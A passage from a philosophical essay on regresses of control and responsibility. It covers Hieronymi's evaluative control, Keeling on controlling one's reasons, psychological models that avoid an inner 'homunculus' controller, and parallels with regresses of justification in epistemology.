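*Reflection and Responsibility* (Hieronymi 2013) raises a more general form of this problem for the view that a person is responsible for the self she has shaped through her own activities. If she was not already responsible for those activities, it is unclear why they should make her responsible for the result. If she was, then some responsibility does not depend on self-shaping.

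A defender of guidance control can avoid the regress by rejecting step 2. Children learn to answer for what they do, and in the process they may come to treat their way of making decisions as their own. Nobody has to control this process. Ownership would then depend on a person's history, but it would not require her to have exercised control earlier.

It is harder to explain why this history gives someone ownership and Plum's does not. His programmers could let him go through a childhood in which he learned to answer for his actions. Ekstrom's appeal to coherence does not explain the difference either, because the programmers could give Plum a coherent set of preferences.

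Bypassed judgement doesn't distinguish Plum from an ordinary person either. The surgeon who implanted new values in a woman bypassed her existing judgement, but Plum had no judgement to bypass when his programmers created him, and neither does a newborn baby. The remaining difference is that the programmers made Plum selfish for a purpose, while ordinary parents usually have no such purpose. That may be a good reason to blame the programmers, but it doesn't reduce what Plum can do. So requiring ownership need not restart the regress, but it may not support the verdict about Case 2 that many people want.

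### Two kinds of control over the mind

Hieronymi thinks much of the trouble comes from how we imagine control. Someone who tidies a desk looks at it, decides how it should be, and moves things until it is that way. She is aware of what she is controlling, and she has discretion, because she can tidy the desk for any reason that seems good enough to her. Voluntary actions are similar. People can raise a hand to win a bet, to make a joke, or just because they are bored.

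It is natural to suppose that people control themselves in the same way, by looking at their lives, deciding how they should be, and then intervening. But anyone who looks at her life like this will find that earlier events can explain each of her decisions, including the decision to intervene. She may then conclude that she has no more real control over her future than over the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Hieronymi finds this conclusion absurd, because people often know how to affect their own futures and nobody knows how to affect the past.

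She compares the mistake with one about personal identity. People who wonder what makes someone the same person over time may imagine an immaterial soul that persists as an ordinary object does. If this picture proves hopeless, we should look for a better account rather than conclude that there are no persons. Similarly, if nobody could control herself as she controls a desk, we should ask whether that was the right model.

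The comparison doesn't refute Strawson or Pereboom, who could reply that the model captures what people have always meant by control. Hieronymi recognises that she must show both that the model fails and that an alternative works. Her alternative is that people control their beliefs and intentions by *settling questions*. When a woman intends to leave a conference early, she has settled the question of whether to leave, without having to get hold of her intention and adjust it. We can ask her why, and she might answer that there was nothing else worth seeing.

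This kind of control does not involve discretion. Suppose a man's partner is unhappy that he has no intention of marrying, and cares much more about the intention than about the wedding. He would gladly have the intention if he never had to go through with it. That gives him a reason to *have* the intention but not to marry, so he can't form it, because to intend to marry he has to settle whether to marry. Similarly, people can't settle whether a butler is guilty by considering how much money they would win for believing it.

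Hieronymi does not consider this lack of discretion a defect. We hold people responsible for their beliefs and intentions because these show what they find true, important or worth doing. If someone could adopt a belief to win a bet, the belief would show only that she wanted to win.

Hieronymi calls this evaluative control, and contrasts it with *managerial* control, which people exercise over their attitudes by acting to change them. For example, a prize committee member who is not supposed to learn who the candidates are can manage her beliefs by leaving the room when colleagues start to discuss the candidates. If she stays and hears good evidence that candidate four is Jones, she settles that question and believes that it is Jones. We can ask for her evidence, and we can criticise her for not having left the room.

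If managerial control were the only kind, a regress would follow, because all managerial control depends on control over actions. Evaluative control avoids this because settling a question does not require operating on anything else first. Like the foundational view, Hieronymi's account allows control without an intermediary. But it does not require a special power of agents, and earlier events can fully explain how someone settles a question. Unlike the reductive view, the account implies that the driver controls her intention in forming it.

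A critic may ask why settling a question should count as activity when it results from an upbringing and a brain that the person did not produce. The critic might suggest that people are active only when they carry out their intentions. Hieronymi replies that she can't make sense of the idea that her intentions form passively and she only carries them out. A defender of the reductive view may find that idea perfectly intelligible. But neither side needs to say that the driver must already have controlled whatever led to her intention.

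### Why reflection cannot supply what is missing

Some philosophers think that people control themselves because they can reflect on their own minds. Hieronymi argues that this ability can't be the source of control, because just observing something gives no control over it. Kant described a creature that could contemplate its happy condition, but instinct governed its movements, so its contemplation changed nothing. To have control, a person who reflects must also be able to change what she finds. But changing oneself is an action, so it can't explain how people control their actions in the first place.

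Someone could say that reflection is a special activity, unlike ordinary action. Hieronymi allows that this may be so, but she asks what the activity is and why it would make people responsible. A more modest claim is that people are responsible for an attitude only if they *could have* reflected on it and changed it. This does not start a regress, because the person doesn't actually have to reflect each time.

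Hieronymi answers the modest claim with an example about impatience. Suppose a teacher gets irritated with students he knows are doing their best. He can usually catch himself, but today he snaps at one of them. He has two faults, his impatience and his failure to manage it. We can blame him for the failure only if he was able to manage his impatience. But the impatience itself already shows disregard for the students, and Hieronymi sees no reason it should count against him only if he could have managed it better.

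Hieronymi compares resentment with distrust. If a woman is unreliable and never had a chance to become otherwise, it may be tragic that nobody trusts her, but it isn't unfair. In Hieronymi's view, resentment is likewise a response to the disregard someone has shown for others. The argument seems less convincing for resentment, which many people feel less strongly when they learn how an offender grew up. Hieronymi would still blame people even in quite extreme cases. In her view, the Betas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose makers conditioned them not to ask too many questions, have suffered a serious wrong but are still answerable for what they do. By the same standard, Plum would presumably be responsible in Case 3.

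She does value the freedom that the Betas lack. People become more authentic, in her sense, when they question both their own inclinations and the assumptions of those around them. They can do this to varying degrees, and they always start from circumstances they did not choose. This gives a sensible meaning to making oneself who one is, without requiring, as Strawson does, that a person choose all of it.

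### Julia's two forecasts

Keeling argues that people can control the reasons for which they act and believe, as well as their actions and beliefs. In one example, Julia believes that it will rain because the News Network forecast predicts it. Her friend Tom, a meteorologist, warns her that this forecast is completely unreliable. He then shows her the Weather Today forecast, which also predicts rain and he says is very reliable. Julia still believes that it will rain, but now because of Weather Today.

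Keeling argues that Julia controls this change because people are accountable for their reasons, and they can be accountable only for what they can control. Suppose Tom has just heard about Smith's incompetence, but he thinks Smith is a bad politician because Smith dresses badly. We think Tom should hold his belief for a better reason, not give it up.

Some philosophers, such as Robert Audi, would accept that a poor motive can reduce the credit someone deserves, but would say that people's obligations are primarily to act in certain ways. Keeling replies that we do tell people they ought to do the right thing for the right reason. This shows that we treat people's reasons as under their control, though we could be mistaken to do so.

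People clearly can't choose their reasons at will. Someone who is offered twenty euros to bake bread can bake it. But if the offer is for baking it *because it would make the other person happy*, and not for the baker's own enjoyment, the baker can't just decide to bake it for that reason. Keeling instead extends the idea of guidance control to reasons. Julia controls her reason because she responds to further reasons that bear on whether it is a good one. When she comes to believe that the News Network forecast is worthless, it stops being her reason, even if it still has some causal influence on her belief. When she comes to believe that Weather Today is reliable, this normally causes its forecast to start sustaining her belief.

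Julia relies on Weather Today because of what Tom told her. She seems accountable for relying on Tom too, since we would expect her to think again if we showed her that he was a poor meteorologist. By the same argument, she must control her reason for trusting him, and therefore be able to respond to reasons about that reason, and so on. This regress might leave her control with no starting point, and she would soon have to consider reasons too complicated for anyone to follow.

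Keeling first points out that only some theories of control face this problem. Ernest Sosa, for example, compares forming a belief to an archer's skilled shot. The archer controls how she shoots as well as whether she hits the target, and believing for a particular reason might similarly be part of a skilled performance. For theories that do rely on responsiveness to reasons, Keeling has four replies.

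Keeling's first reply is that people only need to be *able* to control their reasons. Julia does not have to examine each reason before relying on it, any more than someone who can add must already have added every pair of numbers. Keeling also expects the questions to stop in many cases at fundamental principles about what counts as a good reason. This reply removes the need for an infinite series of acts. But if Julia could not revise a fundamental principle, the transfer principle would imply that she does not control anything that depends on it. So Keeling can stop the regress this way only by rejecting the transfer principle.

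The second reply, about complexity, is that Julia does not need to hold in mind the thought that Tom's testimony is a good reason for believing that the forecast is a good reason for believing that it will rain. She can think that Tom's testimony is a good reason for *that* belief. Keeling compares this with answering a child who keeps asking "why?". Adults may lose patience, but they don't usually get confused. The comparison makes a few more steps plausible, but it does not show that anyone could go on for ever.

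Keeling's third reply, which seems the most important, answers the worry about bedrock. Carolina Sartorio has argued that an agent is responsible for a decision because her reasons and deliberation brought it about, even if she is not responsible for the fact that they did. Keeling agrees that people are responsible because they can respond to reasons, and adds that they can also apply this capacity to their own reasons.

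A young boy might believe whatever the television forecast says, and change his mind when the forecast changes, before he can judge whether forecasters are reliable. Julia has control that he lacks, but his belief still responds to evidence. Control at the first level therefore does not seem to depend on control at the second. If so, Keeling's regress is as harmless as the one about snow.

The last reply is that theories of justified belief face regresses too, so philosophers should work on these problems together. Keeling treats the possibility of endless levels more as a topic for further research than as an objection. That is reasonable if the third reply works, but if each level of control did depend on the next, it would not help that other theories face similar regresses.

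### Movement, attitudes and ultimate responsibility

The frog's strike at a fly suggests that control over movement does not require the full transfer principle. A more plausible, restricted principle is that whatever a person uses *as a means* to her aim must respond to that aim. This explains the hand spasm without requiring control over the aim itself.

Managerial control over attitudes falls under the same restricted principle. The committee member controls what she learns by leaving the room, so she would lose this control if her legs were paralysed or someone locked the door. Her control over a belief when she weighs evidence is different. Kearl, in *Epistemic Control Without Voluntarism*, gives the example of Tia, who draws 99 black balls from an urn of 100 and infers that the last one is black. Ham draws the same balls, but he becomes confident about the last one only because a hammer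 hits his head at just the right angle. For Kearl, they differ because Tia's conclusion comes from a conditional belief, that the last ball is black if the first 99 were. This belief responds to evidence and guides her thinking much as an intention guides a movement. Tia's control over her inference may require this responsiveness, but nothing in the example suggests that she must also have controlled how she acquired it.

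Ultimate responsibility is the only kind that plausibly needs the full principle. If it means that a person's credit or blame must not depend on anything that was not up to her, the principle is almost part of the definition. Strawson's argument is then very strong, and perhaps only someone like Reid, who thinks a person can determine what she does without her character determining it, can resist it.

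It is much less clear that ordinary blame and punishment require responsibility of this kind. Hieronymi herself accepts that a penalty is often unfair if the person had no opportunity to avoid it. But a driver who parks beside a clear sign has a fair opportunity to avoid the fine, even if she never chose to be careless about signs. Strawson's argument would be more troubling if someone wanted to make her suffer simply because she deserved it for being a careless person.

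## Whether the human brain has a central controller

A driver controls her car only if her hands respond to her aim, so something in her must make them respond. This could be a single part of the brain that represents the aim, monitors the hands and directs their movements. Such a part would be a natural candidate for the first link in the chain of control, and experiments can help show whether people have one.

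### The little person in the head

Psychologists use the term "executive control" for the functions that let people regulate their behaviour according to their goals, as when a driver abandons a turn because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. People with damage to the frontal lobes often become impulsive or fail to adjust when circumstances change, so early researchers placed executive control there. Models of the mind then included a "central executive" that directed memory, attention and movement.

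Suppose we say that the driver's central executive keeps her attention on the road as she passes a bright advertisement. The executive must then notice the advertisement, remember where she is going and judge that the road matters more, which are the abilities we wanted to explain. We could give the executive an executive of its own, but then we would have to explain the second one's abilities too. This is the homunculus problem, from the Latin for "little man", and it is Ryle's regress of clever planning applied to the brain.

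Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014), in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*, complain that many psychologists have only replaced one homunculus with several. These psychologists no longer mention a single executive, but they attribute control to functions such as "inhibition" or "updating" without explaining how these work. Saying that a man failed to stop because his inhibition was weak only redescribes what happened. Verbruggen and his colleagues favour a remedy from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted to replace clever homunculi with "armies of such idiots". Each component does something simpler than the ability it helps to explain, so the regress can end at parts that only add up signals or compare them.

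### Corrections that follow the goal

People reliably pick up a cup of coffee, but their hands rarely take exactly the same path twice. In *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, Todorov and Jordan (2002) propose that the best strategy under uncertainty is to allow variation wherever it doesn't affect the task. In *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, they argue that the best controller corrects a departure from the average movement only when it interferes with the goal. If an overseer in the brain instead planned one path and enforced it, the variation would show that it was doing so poorly.

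Suppose someone presses on a scale with two fingers and wants a total force of 10 newtons. They could plan 5 newtons for each finger and correct any departure from that plan. Or they could correct only errors in the total, splitting each correction equally between the fingers because that takes the least effort.

| Left and right finger | Total | Correction to keep each finger at 5 | Correction to keep the total at 10 |
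|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 | 10 | −2 and +2 | None |
| 6 and 6 | 12 | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| 7 and 5 | 12 | −2 and 0 | −1 and −1 |

In the first row, correcting each finger achieves nothing. It can also do harm, because larger commands to the muscles tend to produce larger random errors. Over many attempts, someone who corrects only the total will keep it close to 10 while each finger's share drifts.

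In the full theory, the brain repeatedly estimates the state of the body. Signals from the senses arrive late, so the brain combines them with a prediction of what its recent commands will have done. It then uses a rule to choose a command based on the estimate, the body moves, and the cycle starts again. The rule is "optimal" if it minimises a quantity that typically combines the remaining error with the effort of the muscles. According to Todorov (2004), earlier work had concentrated on finding the best path in advance and had ignored feedback from the senses.

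*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* reports a later test with ten participants. In one session, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In another, the hands made nearly the same movements, but a single cursor showed their average position. On half of the trials, a device pushed one hand to the left or right with a force that depended on the hand's speed.

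Suppose the device pushes the left hand 2 centimetres off course. With two cursors, the left hand must make the whole correction, because any response from the right hand would move its own cursor off target. With one cursor at the average position of the hands, the error is only 1 centimetre. The left hand could correct it by moving back 2 centimetres, or both hands could move 1 centimetre each. If effort grows with the square of the correction, the first option takes 4 units of effort and the second takes 2, so the right hand should help even though the device didn't push it.

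People's corrections changed with the task, as the theory predicts. The study had only ten participants, but each did both tasks and the movements were physically similar, so the goal most likely explains the difference. The researcher set the weights in the cost function to fit movements without any push, which makes the success with pushed movements more impressive. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* cites further support from experiments that mechanically disturb people's movements, and compares the principle to steering a boat, where a gust of wind calls for a more vigorous correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

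*Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review from 2025, still treats optimal control as a good way to explain how people select one movement from the infinitely many that would work. It stresses the similarity of people's movements more than Todorov and Jordan do. The two observations are compatible, since people could take roughly the same path to the cup each time and still differ in the details.

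These results matter for the regress because the person with her fingers on the scale controls the total force without keeping either finger at a particular force, so no part of her has to set and enforce a force for each finger. An overseer also could not determine the movement through its commands alone. *How Morphological Computation Shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* quotes a passage saying that the effect of a brain signal on a limb depends partly on the muscle and on the forces already acting on the limb.

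However, optimal feedback control starts from a goal, which the researcher supplied in the cursor experiment by showing one cursor or two. The theory explains how a goal can steer a movement, but we also need to know how people select one action over another without a little person to do the selecting.

### A race without a referee

Verbruggen and colleagues divide the control of action into detecting a signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. They model selection as a race in which evidence builds up for each possible action, and the first action whose evidence reaches a threshold is selected.

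Suppose a man is choosing between a carrot and a bag of crisps, and the first option to reach 30 units of evidence wins. The carrot gains 5 units every tenth of a second and the crisps gain 4, so the carrot would win after 0.6 seconds, ahead of the crisps at 0.75. If habit gives the crisps a head start of 8 units, they need only 22 more and win after 0.55 seconds. These numbers are invented, and real evidence is noisy. Nothing in the model inspects the two totals and chooses between them. An earlier resolution to eat better could affect the result by giving the carrot a head start instead.

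The same approach changes how we understand stopping. In a common experiment, participants respond as fast as they can to a shape or colour, but on a minority of trials a tone signals that they should withhold the response. Researchers have usually treated the estimated stopping time as the speed of an inhibitory process. But participants must also hear the tone and select stopping as their response. Verbruggen and colleagues describe a study that measured a brain response between 80 and 120 milliseconds after the tone. In people without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), this brain response was larger when they managed to stop than when they failed. Adults with ADHD showed no such difference, which suggests that their trouble with stopping comes partly from poor detection of the tone and not only from weak inhibition.

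Switching between tasks also takes extra time, for example when someone has to name the colour of an object after naming the shape of the previous one. Most researchers think people use this time to interpret the cue, activate the new rule and overcome interference from the old one. Gordon Logan and colleagues have suggested that participants may instead retrieve the response they have learned for each combination of cue and object, without switching rules. This proposal remains controversial, but neither account needs an executive that decides to switch.

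Some control also happens well before the action. One of the three psychologists was cycling towards a junction where a car was waiting to turn into the same road. He had priority, but when he put out his arm to signal, the driver turned at once and knocked him off his bicycle. Verbruggen and colleagues suspect that the driver had prepared the turn so thoroughly that the cyclist's signal set it off. If so, the driver was still acting on his earlier aim, but had too little control when it mattered.

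They admit that a homunculus is still "lurking" in such models. The researcher decides which options enter the race, connects them to the right signals and supplies the rules. To banish this homunculus, we need to explain where the connections and rules come from.

### A gate that learns when to open

*Banishing the Homunculus* (Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, 2006) describes a computer model of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. In one of the model's tasks, digits and letters appear one at a time. If the last digit was 1, the target is an A followed immediately by an X. If it was 2, the target is a B followed immediately by a Y. The right-hand button is correct when a target pair is complete, and the left-hand button is correct at all other times. In the sequence 1, A, X, B, Y, 2, B, Y, the right-hand button is correct at the X and at the last Y, but not at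 the first Y.

To do this, she must keep the digit in mind while replacing one letter with the next. The model therefore needs gates that open for some items and stay shut for others, since a memory that took in everything would lose the digit and one that took in nothing would never store it. Groups of cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, hold the information, and the basal ganglia, a set of structures deep in the brain, open and close the gates. Different groups have separate gates, so one gate can admit a new letter while another protects the digit. Hazy and colleagues estimate that the human prefrontal cortex may have as many as 20,000 such groups.

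If the programmers told each gate when to open, they would be doing the work of the homunculus. Instead, the model learns by trial and error:

1. At first, it stores the digit 1 only by chance.
2. If it still holds the 1 when the A and X arrive, it can work out that it should press the right-hand button, and a correct response earns a reward.
3. The reward increases the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger. This strengthens the connections that opened the gate for the 1.
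4. After many trials, the dopamine signal occurs as soon as the 1 appears, because a stored 1 now predicts a reward. It therefore strengthens the connections at the moment when the model has to store the digit.
5. Storing an irrelevant letter such as C tends to cause mistakes. Dopamine then falls, which makes the gate less likely to open for that letter again.

In the model, learning takes the place of a further controller. The gate opens for the 1 because opening for it led to success in the past, although no part of the model understands why the 1 is worth keeping.

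Some of the evidence comes from people with Parkinson's disease, which lowers dopamine. The model implies that patients should find it harder to learn from good outcomes, and that medication should reverse the pattern. In an experiment Hazy and colleagues describe, patients on medication learned more from good outcomes, while patients who had stopped taking it learned more from bad ones. Healthy people of the same age showed no such difference. In a second experiment, young adults took a low dose of a drug that should increase bursts of dopamine. They became better at taking relevant letters into memory, but had more trouble ignoring those letters when the task changed and the letters became distractions.

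These experiments support the claim that dopamine helps train the gates, but they do not show that the same process could account for something as complicated as planning a career. One reason to think it could is that the circuit may have started out controlling movement. According to *Cognitive Control*, a planned movement stays below the level needed for action until the basal ganglia release it, and similar loops further forward in the brain do the same for goals and rules. One loop can influence another, so a woman can silence a ringing phone instead of answering it because she knows she is driving. Models with this structure can also apply what they learned in one task to a new one.

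Verbruggen and colleagues think that children build their control in a similar way, and that learning has to come before executive control. A small child learns that pushing a certain button turns on a light, and such simple associations later provide the material for abstract rules. But they regard how associations become rules as one of the harder questions in psychology. In one series of experiments, people and a simple network responded to circles that appeared in patterned sequences. Both learned part of the pattern without being told about it. When people worked out the exact rule, they could apply it almost perfectly to new sequences, but the network never could.

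Researchers are still developing the gating model and arguing about it, but none of the alternatives described here requires an overseer. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* extends the model to memory for colours, with larger rewards for more accurate answers. Among the open questions Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly list in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory* is whether dopamine opens the gates across the whole prefrontal cortex at once, which would make it hard to replace a letter and keep the digit. It is also unclear whether cells hold information by firing steadily. Verbruggen and colleagues mention evidence that cells may store a rule in the strength of their connections and then fall almost silent.

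### Is there anyone at the front?

The brain seems to have some hierarchy. In tasks like the one with the digits and letters, information that people must keep for longer activates areas nearer the front of the prefrontal cortex. This pattern might suggest that there is a central controller at the very front.

Lockie (2018), in *Free will and epistemology*, argues that adding a mechanism to control the others leads to a regress. People need to be able to stick to a task and to switch to another, and these abilities conflict. If a third mechanism selects between them, we can ask what determines when to use that mechanism. Someone who keeps adding mechanisms further forward in the brain to answer this will eventually "burst out of the front of the forehead". Lockie prefers the idea that control comes from many interacting loops between perception and action. Verbruggen (2016), in *Executive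 Control of Actions Across Time and Space*, likewise argues that recent findings do not fit a strict hierarchy in which an executive system regulates an impulsive one.

Damage to the prefrontal cortex can severely impair control, but this does not show that the prefrontal cortex is the controller. Unplugging a heating system's thermometer would also ruin its control of temperature, even though the thermometer is not the controller. The effects of damage do show that some parts of the brain matter much more than others for control, so control could be spread across the brain unevenly.

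Suhler and Churchland (2009), in *Control*, say that a person is in control when the relevant brain structures are intact and the levels of many chemicals fall within a suitable range *in combination*. One chemical can be outside its normal range, provided that it is not too far outside and the others are within theirs. They also deny that control has to be conscious. A skilled driver pays attention to where she is going and to unexpected hazards, and leaves most of the steering to processes she does not notice. However, their test for a suitable range relies on clear examples of people who are in control, so it presupposes that we can already recognise control.

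### One circuit, two descriptions

Although these findings count against an inner overseer, they fit both the reductive view and the distributed view. The two views would also predict the same results from two changes to the gating model. If we changed the stored 1 to a 2, the model would start responding to B and Y as the target. A defender of the reductive view could say that the stored digit steers the model's responses as an intention steers the driver's hands, and that nothing had to control the digit first. If we instead jammed the gates, the model would keep the same digit whatever appeared next, and it would fail as soon as the task changed. A defender of the distributed view could say that the digit steers responses only as part of a working circuit.

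The behaviour of some patients with frontal damage seems to favour the distributed view. When the rule in a card-sorting test changes, these patients can say that it has changed but keep sorting by the old one. Knowing the new rule is evidently not enough to change how they sort without the right connections to the rest of the system. But someone who holds the reductive view can reply that these patients know the new rule but haven't formed an effective intention to follow it.

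Learning does not refute the full transfer principle either. It explains how a gate can come to open at the right time without anyone operating it. But the programmers decided what would count as a reward in the model, and infants don't choose what they find rewarding. Strawson could accept the whole model and still say that nobody is ultimately responsible for what this kind of learning produces.

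The findings also do not refute agent causation. Reid and Chisholm held that the *person* causes her decisions, not a small region of her brain, so they would expect a search of the prefrontal cortex to find only parts of a person. Lockie, who defends free will, also denies that the prefrontal cortex contains a controller that causes itself, and he argues that agency emerges from the whole. Evidence that earlier events always settle which option wins the race would be more damaging to Reid, but the models do not provide it. They include random noise to explain why people's responses vary, and a modeller can use such noise whether or not the underlying processes are deterministic. The noise would not help Reid much, though, because a choice that depended on the random firing of a few cells would look like luck.

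## What each answer leaves unexplained

Even if experiments on the brain don't settle which answer is right, we can compare the answers by what each leaves unexplained. A gap may be where explanation properly stops, or it may be a sign that the answer only restates the problem in new terms. Philosophers have studied this difference most closely in the theory of knowledge, where the regress is a chain of reasons.

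Chains of reasons and chains of control have the same possible shapes. *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models* (2023) proves that any network of one-way arrows contains an item with no arrow leading into it, a circle, or an endless path. The proof holds whatever the arrows mean, but whether we can accept each of these depends on their meaning.

### BonJour's dilemma about the first link

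Foundationalists about knowledge think that some beliefs are basic, meaning that their justification does not come from other beliefs. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, asks what could make a belief about the world basic. Presumably it has some feature that gives us a reason to think it true. We could then argue as follows:

1. This belief has the feature.
2. Beliefs with the feature are very likely to be true.
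3. So this belief is very likely to be true.

BonJour thinks that a person's belief is justified only if she grasps the justification herself. If some feature of a supposedly basic belief makes it likely to be true, she must therefore believe, with justification, both that the belief has this feature and that beliefs with this feature are likely to be true. At least one of these premises depends on how the world happens to be, so the first belief rests on another belief about the world and is not basic. If no feature makes the belief likely to be true, she has no reason to hold it.

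We can adapt this dilemma to the driver's choice to turn left. Some feature of the choice may explain why she controls it, such as the "actish" feel that Ginet describes or the fact that she caused her intention. Her control then derives from that feature, and we can ask whether she controls the feature. If no feature explains her control, it is brute, and her choice could then be like a spasm in every respect except that she controls it.

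The best reply is that "derives" has two meanings. A wine glass is fragile because of how its molecules are bonded, not because the molecules are fragile. Similarly, the driver's control over her choice can depend on a feature without coming from control over that feature. Her control can therefore be non-derivative and still have an explanation.

BonJour considers a similar reply about knowledge, which he attributes to the philosopher David Armstrong. On this account, a basic belief can be knowledge if a law of nature connects it with the fact that makes it true, as a law connects a good thermometer's reading with the temperature. The believer need not know about the connection. BonJour objects that, from the believer's own point of view, it is then an accident that her belief is true. He also finds the reply ad hoc, because it drops a general requirement just where the requirement causes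 trouble. Armstrong could not drop the requirement everywhere either, because any true belief would then be justified.

This objection applies to someone who insists on the transfer principle for hands and intentions but exempts the agent's exertion of her power. It is less damaging to the reductive view, which rejects the principle in every case. Rejecting it does not make every cause a source of control, because the driver's hand must still respond to her aim, which a hand in spasm does not do.

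BonJour also argues against the idea that basic beliefs rest on a direct awareness of facts. If this awareness represents the world as being a certain way, it can support a belief but needs support itself. If it doesn't, it needs no support but can't give any. Representing how things are is therefore what enables a state to justify a belief and also what makes the state need justification.

Intentions do not seem to be like this. The driver's intention helps give her control because it guides her hands and sets the standard for success. Neither role seems to require her to control the intention. Even if she is foolish to intend a left turn, that intention can guide her hands as well as a sensible one would. So the regress of control seems easier to stop than the regress of justification.

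### Two parts that depend on each other

The distributed view has no first link, but it must explain how parts that have no control separately can have it together. An invented model shows why this can seem impossible. Suppose the driver's control over her intentions comes only from her control over her values, which shape what she intends. Her control over her values comes only from her control over her intentions, because she changes her values by intending to live differently. Let *x* be her degree of control over her intentions and *y* her degree of control over her values, each between 0 and 1.

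If each passes on half of its control to the other, then *x* = ½*y* and *y* = ½*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = ¼*x*, which is true only if *x* is 0. If each passes on all of its control, then *x* = *y*, which is true for any shared value, so nothing in the circle determines whether she has no control, complete control or something in between.

We can get a definite answer by adding some control from elsewhere. If *x* = 0.3 + ½*y* and *y* is still ½*x*, then *x* is 0.4 and *y* is 0.2. The circle raises her control over her intentions from 0.3 to 0.4, but it doesn't produce the original 0.3. BonJour similarly objects that theories on which coherence strengthens beliefs that already have some justification of their own must still explain where that initial justification comes from.

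A defender of the distributed view should reply that control is not a quantity that the parts pass to each other. Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss two pictures of how one belief might pass justification to another. Justification could be like a basketball, which a player loses by passing it, or like an infection, which a person keeps after spreading it. They find the infection a better comparison, but both pictures require somebody to have the thing first.

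Neither picture fits the heating system, because neither the thermometer nor the heater has any control to pass to the other. If we know how the thermometer's reading, the heater's output and the room's temperature depend on one another, we can work out that the room will return towards 20 degrees after someone opens a window. We can state all of this without mentioning control, so the system's control is not mysterious.

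The reply is less complete when the system has to control its own aims. If heavy traffic makes the driver give up the quick road, she judges that plan by another aim, such as arriving in time for dinner, and she can judge this aim by others too. But if every aim can be revised in light of the rest, many different sets of aims may fit together equally well. This resembles the case in which each part passes on everything and any value solves the equations. The woman with the implanted values had one such coherent set, and she may have had another before the operation.

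The distributed view can explain how a person keeps to her aims and adjusts them to one another, but not why she has this coherent set rather than another. Her history may explain that, but then part of the explanation lies outside the organised whole, in events she mostly did not control.

### A chain with no first link

Endless chains of reasons have had defenders, such as the American philosopher Peter Klein, who began arguing for them around 2000. The usual objection is that nobody can have infinitely many beliefs. Klein replies that a reason only has to be *available* to a person. Someone may never have added 366 and 71, but the fact that the sum is 437 is available to her because she can work it out.

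Similarly, the driver would not have to complete infinitely many acts of control before turning the wheel. It might be enough that, at every level, she could revise what lies behind her intention if she had reason to. This avoids Ryle's endless series of volitions, but it doesn't explain how any control arises in the chain.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg explain that Thomas Aquinas and other medieval philosophers thought only some chains of causes need a first member. In one such chain, a hand moves a stick, and the stick moves a stone because the hand is moving the stick. These philosophers thought a line of fathers needs no first member, because Isaac, for example, does not father Jacob by having been fathered by Abraham. If the transfer principle is true, control is like the chain of hand, stick and stone, since the driver's hand gives her control over the wheel only because she controls her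 hand.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg nevertheless show that an endless chain can sometimes determine a value without a first member. They use the example of a bacterium whose chance of having a trait depends on whether its mother had it. Suppose the chance is 0.9 if the mother had the trait and 0.2 if she did not. The table shows a descendant's chance of having the trait, depending on whether a given ancestor had it.

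| Generations since the ancestor | If the ancestor had the trait | If the ancestor lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

Each generation reduces the ancestor's influence to 70 per cent of what it was, so after twenty generations it hardly matters whether the ancestor had the trait. In an endless line with the same chances throughout, the probability *p* of having the trait is the same for mother and daughter. This means that *p* = 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), so we can calculate that *p* is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, without assuming a first bacterium.

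Control could behave like this only if it had a counterpart to the 0.2, the chance of having the trait when the mother lacked it. That counterpart would be the degree of control that a link gives the driver when she does not control the link behind it. By the transfer principle, this degree is zero. If we replace the 0.2 with 0, the equation becomes *p* = 0.9*p*, whose only solution is 0. If we also replace the 0.9 with 1, any value of *p* solves it, as in the circle where each part passed on everything.

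So an endless chain of this kind can give the driver a definite amount of control only if the transfer principle is false. But if it is false, she does not need an endless chain, because her control can start with an intention she does not control. Going further back might still *increase* her control. In the table, a chain that starts with no control reaches 0.2 after one step and 0.648 after ten, and it approaches 0.67 as it gets longer, so making it endless adds little after the first ten steps.

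Atkinson and Peijnenburg take their original result to show how an endless series of reasons can justify a belief. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that their examples give us no reason to think so, once we consider what the people in them base their beliefs on. A biologist who thinks the chance is about two thirds presumably relies on experiments with mothers and daughters and a short calculation, not on infinitely many facts about ancestors. Similarly, a formula could assign the driver a degree of control of 0.67 without showing that her control comes from an endless chain.

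### What connects the driver to her action

Another regress arises when we ask how an agent is related to her own action. In *Bradley's Regress and a Problem in Action Theory*, Steward considers the natural answer that people *perform* their actions. But if a driver performed her turning of the wheel, her performing of it seems to be another action, which she would also have to perform, and so on. Saying that she *caused* her turning of the wheel is no better. Davidson asked whether an agent causes her action by acting. If she does, the regress returns, and if she doesn't, it is hard to understand how she causes it intentionally.

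Steward compares this with a regress that the British philosopher F. H. Bradley found in the idea that things have properties. Suppose an apple is red because it stands in a relation, called instantiation, to the property of redness. We then seem to need a further relation to connect the apple, redness and instantiation, another to connect all four, and so on without end.

Steward thinks both regresses begin when we turn part of a sentence into the name of a thing. "The driver turned the wheel" is complete. If we replace the verb with a noun, we have a driver and a turning, and we look for another verb, such as "performed", to connect them. But we can turn that verb into a noun as well, and then we need another verb.

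Bradley concluded that reality does not consist of separate things with properties. Applied to action, that conclusion would mean that there are no agents and no actions, and Steward regards it as a last resort.

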